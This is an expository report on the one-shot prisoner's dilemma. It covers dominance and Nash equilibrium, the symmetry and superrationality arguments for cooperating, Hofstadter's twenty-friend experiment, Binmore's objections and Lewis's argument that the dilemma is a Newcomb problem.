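# The Prisoner's Dilemma in Acausal and Anticipatory Decision Reasoning

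## What is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and why does the usual reasoning say to defect?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both do worse than if both had cooperated. Social scientists use the game to model arms races, pollution and the funding of public goods.

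Suppose the two players in a prisoner's dilemma reason alike, so that whatever one decides, the other will probably decide too. Since the 1960s, some writers have argued that such a player should cooperate, even though her choice has no effect on the other's. This reasoning is acausal because the player chooses partly for what her choice indicates, or logically implies, about events it does not cause. It is usually also anticipatory, meaning that she bases her choice on a prediction of what she and the other player will decide. Cooperation needs such an argument because the ordinary case for defecting is strong.

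### The prisoners and where they came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two people, Tanya and Cinque, who have been arrested for robbing a bank and put in separate cells. Each cares much more about going free than about what happens to the other. A prosecutor makes them both the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. To confess, a prisoner must leave a note with the jailer before morning. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

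Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in January 1950, shortly before the story about prisoners was attached to it. They worked at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that had hired mathematicians to study military strategy, and wanted to find out whether real players would play as John Nash's theory predicted. Two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, played a hundred rounds for pennies. As Roth (1993) recounts in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, playing according to the theory would have earned one of them nothing and the other 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar respectively. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents. Flood and Dresher counted this as evidence against the theory. Nash disagreed, for a reason that is explained below and matters for the rest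 of this report.

Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician who spent 1949–50 at Stanford, invented the story of the prisoners. His office at Stanford was in the psychology building, and the psychology department's chairman got him to explain game theory to the graduate students. In a 1977 recording, published in Princeton University's *The Princeton Mathematics Community in the 1930s* (1985), he recalled wanting an example in which one player's gain was not simply the other's loss, and adding the prisoners for "psychological color".

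It is less clear whether Tucker also named the game. Many accounts credit him with the name, including Douglas Hofstadter's column *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983). But Tucker's notes from May 1950, which Rasmusen (2005) has made available, are titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now gives a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa as the first appearance of "prisoner's dilemma" in print. Tucker may have used the phrase aloud before then.

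### The payoffs

Prison sentences are awkward to reason with, so game theorists replace them with numbers that stand for how good each outcome is for a player. Four numbers are enough. The *temptation* goes to a player who defects against a cooperator, the *reward* to each of two cooperators, the *punishment* to each of two defectors, and the *sucker's payoff* to a player who cooperates against a defector. Any game in which the four come in that order, from best to worst, is a prisoner's dilemma. The standard payoffs from here on are 3, 2, 1 and 0:

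| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 for you, 2 for the other | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
| **You defect** | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

A second story from the same encyclopedia entry fits these numbers exactly. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each prefers the other's color. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each player values their original cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both give, each has a cap worth 2. If both keep, each has a cap worth 1. If only Rose gives, Bill has two caps worth 3 in total and Rose has none.

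With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, which is easier to see with the caps than in the prison story. If Rose hands over her cap, she loses something she values at 1 and Bill gains something he values at 2, whether or not he hands over his. So each would like to receive the other's cap, but neither has a selfish reason to give up their own.

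### Why defecting dominates

If Bill gives Rose his cap, she gets 2 if she gives him hers and 3 if she keeps it. If Bill keeps his cap, she gets 0 if she gives him hers and 1 if she keeps it. Either way, Rose is better off by 1 if she keeps her cap. One option *dominates* another when it gives a better result whatever the other player does, so here defecting dominates cooperating. Bill can reason the same way, so both keep their caps and get 1 each, when they could have got 2 each by both giving.

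Rose needs to know only her own payoffs to see that she should keep her cap. She doesn't need to know what Bill wants, whether he is rational, or what he thinks about her. Bill would need to know more if he preferred a fair swap to having both caps. He would then have no dominant option, because he would do best to give if Rose gives and to keep if she keeps. If he knew her payoffs and knew that she was rational, he could work out that she would keep her cap, so he would keep his. The result would be the same, but Bill would have reached it through a prediction. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the case for defecting requires no prediction, which is a large part of its appeal.

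Looking for a *Nash equilibrium* leads to the same result. This is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Players could also choose at random, but cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the opponent does, so a player who cooperates with any positive probability would do better to always defect. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium.

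A defender of dominance can still call two defectors rational, even though two cooperators would have done better, because neither defector could have got the 2 by choosing differently. If Rose had given her cap away, she would have had 0, because Bill was keeping his. She needed Bill to cooperate, and on this view no choice of hers could have made him do so.

### What "one-shot" rules out

Nash objected that the RAND experiment's hundred rounds between the same two people were one long game, not a hundred prisoner's dilemmas. In a long game, a player's plan can include reactions to what the other has done so far. One such plan he described was to cooperate until the other player defects, then always defect.

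Suppose that after every round there is an even chance of another, so the players can expect two rounds in all. If both follow Nash's plan, each can expect 2 a round, or 4 in total. A player who defects at the start gets 3 in that round and 1 in each later round, of which she can expect one, so she also makes 4. If the chance of another round is higher than one half, she does better to cooperate. Her reason is an ordinary causal one that a perfectly selfish person can accept, since her cooperation today brings about the other player's cooperation tomorrow.

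Nash did not think this justified cooperation when the players know in advance that there will be exactly a hundred rounds. In the last round, cooperating can't affect later play, so both defect. Since they will defect in the last round regardless, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninety-ninth either, and so on back to the first. But he doubted that people could follow this reasoning through a hundred steps, and expected them to play as if they didn't know when the game would end. In a game played once, the only round is also the last, so the case for defecting doesn't require those steps.

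Reputation works like repeated play, except that the later rounds are with different partners. If Rose's next trading partner will hear how she treated Bill, she loses something later by keeping her cap. Enforceable promises change the payoffs directly. Suppose the two players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays a fine of 2. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1 instead of 3, and defecting against a defector yields −1 instead of 1. Cooperating is now the dominant choice, so the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

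Talk alone doesn't change the payoffs, and defecting remains dominant even if the players make promises that nobody can enforce. The game excludes talk because it lets the players influence each other. If Rose persuades Bill to cooperate and then cooperates herself, their conversation explains why their choices match. When the players are in separate cells, play only once and are not watched, any match between their choices must have some other explanation.

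### Payoffs that already include kindness

Many people feel that cooperating is the decent thing to do. If a player cares about that, the payoffs should include it, and the game may then no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. For example, when Rose gives Bill her cap, she loses 1 and he gains 2. If she cares about his gains more than half as much as her own, she is better off giving him the cap whatever he does. Cooperating then dominates for her, so she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, and her choice doesn't show whether a player in one should cooperate.

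This is why the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, on the site Read the Sequences, calls the usual presentation fake. It asks readers to imagine being wholly selfish, and he thinks human beings cannot do that on request. He offers a case in which they don't have to. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. To produce the substance, humanity has to work with a "paperclip maximizer" from another dimension, an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist in its own universe and feels neither pleasure nor pain. The two have never met and will never meet again. Each has a single chance to grab an extra share of the substance, but grabbing destroys some of it. If neither grabs, humanity saves two billion lives and the paperclip maximizer gains two paperclips. If only humanity grabs, it saves three billion lives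 and the paperclip maximizer gets nothing. If only the paperclip maximizer grabs, it gets three paperclips and humanity saves no one. If both grab, humanity saves one billion lives and the paperclip maximizer gets one paperclip.

These are the standard payoffs, counted in billions of lives for humanity and in single paperclips for the other side. Most readers really do prefer to defect against a cooperator here, because giving up a billion lives for two paperclips would be outrageous and there is nobody on the other side to feel betrayed. Yet both parties still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and for humanity the difference is a billion lives.

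Yudkowsky's example removes niceness as a reason for cooperating. This point does not depend on his claim that people cannot imagine being selfish, for which he offers no evidence. He does not conclude that one should defect, and says in a postscript that rational agents can sometimes reach mutual cooperation in a one-shot game, when the other player will cooperate if it expects you to do the same. But any justification for cooperating has to work between players who care nothing for each other.

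### Causing and indicating

Any justification for cooperating has to rely on the idea that one person's choice can be evidence about another's. Explaining that idea takes two pieces of elementary probability.

Ann and Ben had the same teacher and take the same true-or-false tests in different towns. On the last 100 questions, Ann answered "true" 50 times and "false" 50 times. Ben answered "true" on 40 of the questions where Ann answered "true" and on 10 of those where she answered "false". Based on this record, the *conditional probability* that Ben answers "true", given that Ann does, is 40 out of 50, or 0.8. Given that Ann answers "false", it is 10 out of 50, or 0.2. If we don't know Ann's answer, the probability that Ben answers "true" is 0.5.

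Suppose someone holds a ticket that pays 10 if Ben's next answer is "true" and nothing otherwise. The ticket's *expected value* is the average of the possible payments, each weighted by its probability. It is 5 before the holder learns anything about Ann. The holder should raise it to 8 after learning that Ann wrote "true".

Ann's answer had no effect on Ben's. If someone had jogged her elbow and spoiled her paper, he would still have written the same answer. Their answers go together because Ann and Ben had the same schooling. Ann's answer therefore *indicates* Ben's without *causing* it, even to Ann herself: when she finds herself writing "true", she has reason to think that Ben is probably doing the same.

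However, the record comes from tests that Ann answered sincerely. If she held the ticket and began writing "true" just to improve her prospects, the record would no longer be a reliable guide to Ben's answers, because he would have no ticket and so no such motive. The prisoner's dilemma is different because both players face the same payoffs, so any reason one player has for a choice is also available to the other.

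Philosophers disagree about how a rational person should use evidence of this sort. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), a person should choose the option with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. If choosing an option is evidence of something good, that counts in the option's favour, even if the person cannot influence the good thing. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), a person should choose the option whose effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed whatever the choice cannot affect.

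The two rules give the same advice for most decisions, but they can differ in the prisoner's dilemma, as Rose's case shows. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that Bill will give her his cap, giving hers is worth 1 to her on average and keeping it is worth 2. If she thinks the chance is 90%, the figures are 1.8 and 2.8. Keeping is worth 1 more at any estimate, as long as she uses the same estimate for both options. But if Bill reasons as she does, she might think he is likely to give if she gives and likely to keep if she keeps, so she would use a different estimate for each option. The question is then whether predicting that the other player will choose as she does gives her a reason to cooperate.

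## How does the symmetry argument reach cooperation, and where is it said to fail?

According to the symmetry argument, it does. For Rose and Bill, who can each give their cap or keep it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rose and Bill are both rational, and each knows this about the other.
2. They face the same problem, with the same options, payoffs and information.
3. Rational players who face the same problem choose alike.
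4. So either both will give or both will keep.
5. Each gets 2 if both give and 1 if both keep.
6. So each should give.

The dominance argument compares Rose's payoffs with Bill's choice held fixed. Keeping gets her 3 rather than 2 if he gives, and 1 rather than 0 if he keeps. Step 4 rules out the 3 and the 0, because if the players are sure to match, Rose can get only 2 by giving or 1 by keeping. The argument doesn't depend on kindness, so it would apply equally to humanity and the paperclip maximizer if they reasoned alike.

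### Rapoport and Davis

Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport's 1966 book *Two-Person Game Theory* and compares the players to two good students working on the same sum. Rapoport did not press the argument strongly and later favored a different solution based on "metagames", in which players choose policies for responding to each other's policies rather than choosing single moves.

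The philosopher Lawrence Davis set out the symmetry argument in numbered steps and defended it for the game played once, in papers of 1977 and 1985. *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) reports that he held cooperation to be rational under certain conditions.

The symmetry argument needs *common knowledge* of rationality, meaning that each player knows that both are rational, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Suppose Rose and Bill are both rational, but Bill thinks Rose picks at random. He has no reason to expect their choices to match, so he keeps his cap. If Rose knows what he thinks of her, she should expect him to keep it, so step 4 fails for her too.

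### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

The best-known version of the argument comes from Hofstadter's June 1983 column in *Scientific American*, reprinted with a postscript in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as their move against all nineteen others. For each pairing, the magazine would pay $3 each to two cooperators and $1 each to two defectors. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would make $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. A lone defector would make $95, and the other nineteen would make $54 each.

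Hofstadter told his friends to get as much money as they could, without caring whether they beat the others. They were not to consult anyone, and they had to phone in their answers and reasons the day his letter arrived. He hoped that everyone would cooperate and expected that most would.

Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Any one of the cooperators would have made $39 by defecting.

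Most of the defectors Hofstadter quotes gave some form of the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the choice to two buttons, one of which always pays more. Dorothy Denning reasoned the same way, while her husband Peter cooperated. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, known for showing how well cooperation can do in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating, then defected because his choice would not affect anyone else's. Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical puzzles, defected with a sigh after getting caught in a regress of guesses about other people's guesses. The regress reminded him of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor, which the philosopher David Lewis had already equated with the prisoner's dilemma.

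Hofstadter didn't like the cooperators' reasons any more. Chris Morgan flipped a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be swindled than swindle someone, and would enjoy $3 earned by cooperating more than $10 earned by defecting. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

Scott Buresh came closest to the symmetry argument. He assumed that everyone reasoned as he did, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and inferred that six or seven of the twenty players would cooperate. He then defected, because he calculated that defecting against such a group would pay him about three times as much as cooperating. Hofstadter objected that this calculation favors defection whatever the number of cooperators. Buresh had used himself as a sample of the others until the last step, which he took as if nobody else would take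 it.

In the experiment, bright people did not find the argument for themselves, but that does not settle whether the argument is sound. Hofstadter had called the recipients bright in his letter, and he later wished he had added that all of them should choose by reasoning alone and that all of them were reading this same instruction.

### Superrationality

After seven calls, five people had chosen to defect and two to cooperate. The same ratio among twenty people would give about fourteen defectors and six cooperators, which was the final result. Hofstadter points out that seven people's choices can be a guide to thirteen others' without telepathy, because people are similar and similar pressures act on them. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other.

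Hofstadter thinks that if reasoning alone can settle the dilemma, all rational players will cooperate or all will defect, because a valid argument is valid for everyone. Each player can then see that cooperation is better for her, since she gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects. He calls players *superrational* if they reason this way and take into account that the others are superrational too. The definition is deliberately circular, since each player has to rely on the others to rely on her.

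Superrational players share a method of choosing, and the method can involve chance. With the standard payoffs, if both players cooperate with probability *p*, each has an expected payoff of 2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)², or 1 + *p*. This is highest when both are certain to cooperate. But if the temptation is 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff becomes 1 + 3*p* − 2*p*², which peaks at 2.125 when *p* is 3/4, compared with 2 from certain cooperation. In general, certain cooperation is the best shared method only if the temptation and the sucker's payoff add up to no more than twice the reward. If they add up to more, two superrational players will sometimes make different moves, so step 4 needs rewording to state only that their methods match.

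### The fallacy of the twins

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument the fallacy of the twins, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his 1994 treatment as an extended rebuttal. He thinks the argument correctly solves a different game. If Bill must do whatever Rose does, Rose decides for both of them, and she should choose mutual cooperation, which gives her 2, over mutual defection, which gives her 1. That game has only one player, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma two people choose independently and all four outcomes are possible.

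Binmore takes the same view of players who are less alike. He holds that any correlation between their choices, however weak, means they are not choosing independently and so are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Defenders reply that "independently" can mean either without influence or without correlation. *A Case for Cooperation*, an online essay, argues that the usual analysis wrongly assumes the players are independent because they sit in separate cells. The separation prevents one prisoner from influencing the other, but their decisions can still be correlated, just as Ann's and Ben's test answers were correlated even though they were in different towns.

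The formal definition of a game supports the defenders. Bonanno notes in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the definition covers only who the players are, what each can choose and how each ranks the outcomes. It leaves open what they believe about each other, so Rose can expect Bill to match her without having left the prisoner's dilemma. Bonanno also quotes two philosophers, William Harper and Robert Stalnaker, who do treat independence as part of the game. But they mean that neither player's choice can influence the other's, and the defenders accept that. Binmore's claim about correlation is therefore too strong, though he is right that Rose's expectation of a match does not remove the unmatched outcomes from the table. The rules still allow her to end up with both caps, even if she is sure she won't.

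### Shared reasons for defecting

Binmore makes another point that does not depend on how one defines the game. If only one of the two choices is rational, and Bill is rational, then Bill will make that choice even if Rose makes the other. From step 3, Rose can infer what Bill will do if she reasons well, but not what he will do if she reasons badly.

If keeping the cap is the rational choice, two rational players will match, as step 4 requires, by both keeping. Rose could not have got the 2 by giving, because Bill would still have been rational and kept his cap. Collins (2022) accepts this result in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, where two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. He concludes that two rational and selfish prisoners will both confess, and that the extra four years do not show that either reasoned wrongly.

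Hofstadter would say that this takes for granted what the players are trying to find out. While Rose is still thinking, she does not know which choice is rational, but she knows that Bill will reach the same answer. A schoolgirl halfway through her division can say that the boy in California will write 49 if the answer is 49, and 39 if it is 39. Rose can say the same about giving and keeping, and then ask which answer would be better for her.

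But that last question has no counterpart in arithmetic. If someone offered both children $57 for writing 49 and $19 for writing 39, 507 divided by 13 would still be 39. Hofstadter says that a player convinced by her own reasoning should expect the others to agree with her, whether it led her to C or to D. The universality of reason therefore gives the players a reason to expect matching choices, but something else has to favor mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

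Defenders think the payoffs can do this. Reasoning about what to do, unlike division, aims at good results, and a standard of rationality that leaves everyone who follows it with 1 looks worse than one that leaves them all with 2. Believers in dominance answer that Rose is deciding what to do with one cap, not picking a standard for everyone. Much of the later debate is about whether those are really different decisions.

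### Switching at the last moment

Suppose Rose accepts the symmetry argument and is sure that Bill will give her his cap. She will get 2 if she gives hers and 3 if she keeps it. Collins thinks this incentive to keep the cap refutes the argument. He holds that a decision is rational only if it is stable when the player compares it with the alternative, and a player who is sure of the other's cooperation always gains by switching to defection. Mutual defection, the game's only Nash equilibrium, passes this test.

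Defenders reply that Rose was sure of Bill only because he reasons as she does. If she has now found a good reason to keep her cap, he will have found it too, so she should no longer expect him to give. Hofstadter illustrates this with a story about two concerts on the same night. You and your friend Jane have nearly identical tastes in music. You are going to the better concert, and you wish Jane would go to the other and tell you about it. Her report would be worth having because she shares your taste, but for the same reason she will go to the better concert too.

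He applies this even when the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on the table. Someone who catches a mistake in her division and changes her answer from 49 to 39 also changes her mind about what the other envelopes contained all along, without imagining that their contents changed. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting should likewise change her mind about what the others wrote.

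This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to be the only player to notice the advantage of switching, but it does not show that Rose should give her cap away. Whatever Bill's envelope contains, she will be better off by 1 if she keeps her cap, and changing her mind affects only what she expects to find in the envelope. Unlike a causal decision theorist, an evidential decision theorist counts that expectation as a reason for choosing one way or the other.

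### What will happen and what could happen

In all these disputes, one side is talking about what will happen and the other about what could happen. Rose may be certain that she and Bill will make the same choice, so her beliefs rule out the outcomes in which one gives and the other keeps. Those outcomes may still be causally possible, because nothing prevents her from keeping her cap while he gives his.

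Bonanno defines a choice as rational if it is the best one given the person's preferences and beliefs. A player who believes "if I cooperate, so will he, and if I defect, so will he" is therefore rational to cooperate. The definition is lenient enough that the followers of a radio preacher who gave up their jobs and homes because they expected the Rapture in May 2011 also count as rational. Anyone who thinks the cooperator is irrational has to find fault with her beliefs.

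The usual objection to a player who reasons by symmetry is that she treats a change in her own choice as if it would change the other player's. Bonanno states this precisely as a condition that Rose's beliefs about what Bill might do must stay the same when she imagines making the other choice. Under this condition, cooperation is never rational in the prisoner's dilemma because defection dominates, but cooperation can be rational if the condition is dropped. The general principles of coherent belief revision do not include the condition, so a player can violate it without contradicting herself. Critics therefore have to argue for it separately, and they do so on the ground that a deliberating player should consider what her choice could bring about.

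In a 1999 paper that Bonanno summarizes, Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green asked whether likeness between the players could ever satisfy such a critic. They count an outcome as causally possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. The laws would therefore have to guarantee that the two players choose alike for the outcomes in which they choose differently to be impossible. But neither choice could cause the other, or the players would no longer be in the dilemma.

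Bicchieri and Green used a model from quantum mechanics to suggest that two people's choices might in principle be correlated without either influencing the other. Physicists can prepare two particles together, measure them far apart and find perfectly correlated results, although neither measurement sends a signal to the other. Bicchieri and Green concluded that this reading of the symmetry assumption may be coherent but is open to dispute.

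The original symmetry argument assumes far less than a law of nature that makes both players choose alike. It assumes that both are rational and face the same problem, which gives Rose a reason to expect their choices to match. Two bank robbers in separate cells are not bound by such a law. The closest case in the literature on the dilemma is an exact replica of oneself, built so that it necessarily does the same thing.

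### Players who do not reason this way

Step 3 is about rational players, but the argument works only if the players accept it. Policansky is rational by most standards, and he defects on grounds of dominance, whatever Rose concludes about symmetry. Against him, she gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Brenner cooperates to protect his reputation, so against him she gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. Neither man's choice depends on the reasoning she follows, so she can't infer his choice from her own, and dominance applies again.

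In the LessWrong discussion of gwern (2012), *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, the commenter orthonormal wrote that he would cooperate without hesitation against copies of himself. Among Hofstadter's twenty friends, though, he would in effect be choosing only for those who were thinking along the same lines, so he would first have to guess how many there were.

Under Hofstadter's payoffs, the symmetry argument favors cooperation only if enough players follow it. Suppose that *b* of the twenty players, including you, follow the argument, and that *c* of the rest cooperate for reasons of their own. If your group cooperates, you get 3 dollars from each of the other cooperators, for a total of 3(*b* − 1 + *c*). If your group defects, you get 19 + 4*c*. Cooperating is better only if 3*b* is more than 22 + *c*. When everyone outside the group defects, the group needs at least eight members. When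 six outsiders cooperate, it needs at least ten, because there are more cooperators to exploit. Since none of Hofstadter's friends seemed to be thinking this way, orthonormal concluded that the right answer to the letter had been to defect.

Caspar Oesterheld, replying in the same discussion, drew the opposite conclusion. If someone first thinks of the argument while reading the letter, her own case is her only evidence about whether people like her will think of it and act on it. Her decision should therefore be strong evidence about what the others will do. It would be weaker evidence today, when she may already have read studies of how people choose in such problems. How strong the evidence is depends on how similar the players are, and Hofstadter's friends turned out to be less similar to him than he had supposed.

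Even players who all see the merits of cooperating may not trust one another to do it. Hofstadter describes a game he got from a friend, the logician Robert Wolf. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who is sure of the others does best to hold back, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. But she needs more than a one-in-ten chance that all nineteen others will hold back, so each of them must be about 89% likely to do so if their choices are independent. A player who worries that one person may waver notices that she is wavering herself, infers that everyone is, and pushes. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt, and thinks clever players are more prone to it because they see the danger sooner. Wolf said he would push even if the other nineteen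 were logicians.

Hofstadter also tested whether readers would act superrationally after he had explained the idea to them. His June column announced a lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and anyone could claim any number of entries on one postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. Their best common policy was for each to roll an imaginary die with 6,667 sides and enter once if a chosen number came up, which would have given an average prize of nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 postcards and letters arrived. Of these, 1,133 claimed a single entry, and fourteen claimed a googolplex, a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Readers who had rolled the die and lost had no reason to write, though a few did, so the postcards do not show how many people followed the argument. However many did, a single claim for a googolplex was enough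 to reduce the prize to almost nothing.

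## Is the prisoner's dilemma the same problem as Newcomb's?

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, and that the cells and the predictor are inessential details. This matters for the symmetry argument because people still disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem, even though its predictor is stipulated to be nearly always right, which leaves little room to doubt that the prediction will match the choice.

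### The predictor and the two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem named after him. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a friend of Newcomb's in 1963 and published it in 1969. In it, you face two boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A being with a superb record of predicting people's choices, including yours, has already predicted what you will do. If it expected you to take only the opaque box, it put the million inside. If it expected you to take both, or to leave the choice to chance, it left the opaque box empty. You know all this.

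| | The being predicted one box | The being predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **You take only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking one box relies on the predictor's record. Suppose you think the predictor is 99% likely to be right, whichever choice you make. Taking only the opaque box then has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the opaque box.

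The argument for taking both boxes is the dominance argument again. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. Nozick imagines that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that someone has been staring into it for a week. Whatever that person sees, taking both boxes still gets you the extra $1,000.

*Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) consists mostly of Nozick's comments on the letters that *Scientific American* received about the problem. Of the first 148 readers who tried to solve it, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed some way of cheating or rejected the conditions of the problem. Many one-boxers thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that a two-boxer fully expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks that taking both is best. Similarly,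 a player in the prisoner's dilemma can fully expect her partner to defect, leaving them both worse off than if they had cooperated, and still think that defecting is best.

Nozick favors taking both boxes, and he uses an example to show why evidence alone should not override dominance. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of an inherited disease, and the gene responsible also inclines people toward scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young too. Nozick thinks it would be "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because nothing the man does now can change who his father is. But he warns that whatever makes this case clearer than Newcomb's may also be a reason to decide the two differently, so a two-boxer who uses the example has to explain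 why it is clearer.

The 1969 paper also contained a prisoner's dilemma between twins, in which each twin's choice is strong evidence of the other's. In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975), Steven Brams described the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. He applied Newcomb's assumption that one player's choice is predictable to both prisoners, treating one as a leader and the other as a follower. Lewis thought that calling the two problems "related" understated the connection.

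### From the predictor to the other prisoner

Lewis begins by changing the payoffs of the dilemma. In his version, Rose and Bill are in separate rooms, and each can take $1,000 or leave it. If Bill leaves his thousand, Rose gets a million. If Rose leaves hers, Bill gets a million. Rose's possible winnings are the same as those in the table above, with Bill's choice in place of the prediction. They are also in the right order for a prisoner's dilemma, since she does best by taking her thousand while Bill leaves his, and worst by leaving hers while Bill takes his.

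In Lewis's account, three facts define Rose's problem:

1. She can take a thousand or leave it.
2. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will.
3. She will get the million if and only if Bill leaves his thousand.

The first two facts also hold for the chooser in Newcomb's problem. Her third is that she will get the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave her thousand. Lewis changes this condition one piece at a time until it becomes the condition about Bill.

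David Lewis argues that the prediction in Newcomb's problem need not come before the choice, since scientists credit a new theory with predicting things they have already observed. Making the prediction early is just a convenient way to ensure that the choice cannot affect it. The prediction could come during or after the choice without changing the problem, as long as the choice had no influence on it. Likewise, it makes no difference whether the two prisoners choose at the same moment or one after the other.

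Newcomb's problem doesn't require anyone to make a prediction. A computer could analyze the chooser and send a pulse of current to a machine that loads the box, without anyone forming a belief about what she will do. The problem requires only that the million dollars depend on the outcome of what Lewis calls a "potentially predictive process", one whose outcome could justify a prediction of her choice.

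He thinks the best process of this kind is simulation. To find out whether Rose will leave her thousand, one builds a replica of her, puts it in a replica of her situation and sees what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working model, a pattern of bits in a computer or even marks on paper. Newcomb's condition then becomes that Rose will get her million if and only if her replica leaves its thousand.

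Lewis's last step depends on how unreliable a replica can be. He calculates that, with a thousand and a million dollars at stake, the two ways of deciding lead to different choices even when the replica is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. The most readily available replica of Rose is then another person in the same situation, namely Bill. Replacing the replica with Bill gives the third condition of the prisoner's dilemma.

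The reduction applies easily to the two caps. Rose's own cap, worth 1 to her, corresponds to the thousand she can see, and Bill's cap, worth 2 to her, corresponds to the possible million. The payoffs in Hofstadter's letter fit less neatly, because defecting gains $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector. A Newcomb problem with those payoffs would need a visible box whose value depended on the prediction. Taking both boxes would still dominate, and one-boxers would still expect a reliable predictor to leave them with $3 if they took one box and $1 if they took both, so one-boxers and two-boxers would still disagree.

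### One opinion in two guises

Some people take one box in Newcomb's problem because they believe, correctly, that those who leave the thousand will probably get the million. Others cooperate with a like-minded partner in the prisoner's dilemma because they believe, also correctly, that cooperators will probably meet with cooperation. Lewis says that these are the same opinion. Taking both boxes and defecting also reflect a single opinion, because in each case the person reasons that taking the smaller prize won't affect whether she gets the larger one.

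Lewis takes the thousand in both problems, however alike the partners are and however sure they are that they will decide alike. He calls defecting "ratting" because he considers it rational. But the identity of the two problems supports neither side. Someone certain that one should take one box can use it to argue for cooperating with a twin, just as Lewis can use it to argue for defecting. It does rule out taking one box because the predictor is reliable and then defecting against a partner whose choice is just as reliable a guide to one's own.

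Of the *Scientific American* readers who picked an option, 71% took one box, while 70% of Hofstadter's twenty friends defected. These were different people, but one person could consistently make both choices. The readers knew that the predictor was almost never wrong, whereas Hofstadter's friends had to guess how similarly the other nineteen would think. A person who took one box could defect against strangers simply because she thought their choices were only weakly correlated with her own.

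### Matching choices for unrelated reasons

Jordan Howard Sobel accepted that some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems but denied in 1985 that all of them are. He focused on dilemmas in which a player is nearly certain that the other player will do as she does. Even then, her choice may not be evidence about the other player's choice.

Suppose Rose is 98% sure that she will keep her cap and, from what she has heard about Bill, 98% sure that he will keep his. She thinks the two choices are unrelated, so the probability that they match is about 96%. But if she gave her cap away, she would still think Bill only 2% likely to give his. Giving has an expected value of 0.04 and keeping 1.04, so even an evidential decision theorist would keep the cap.

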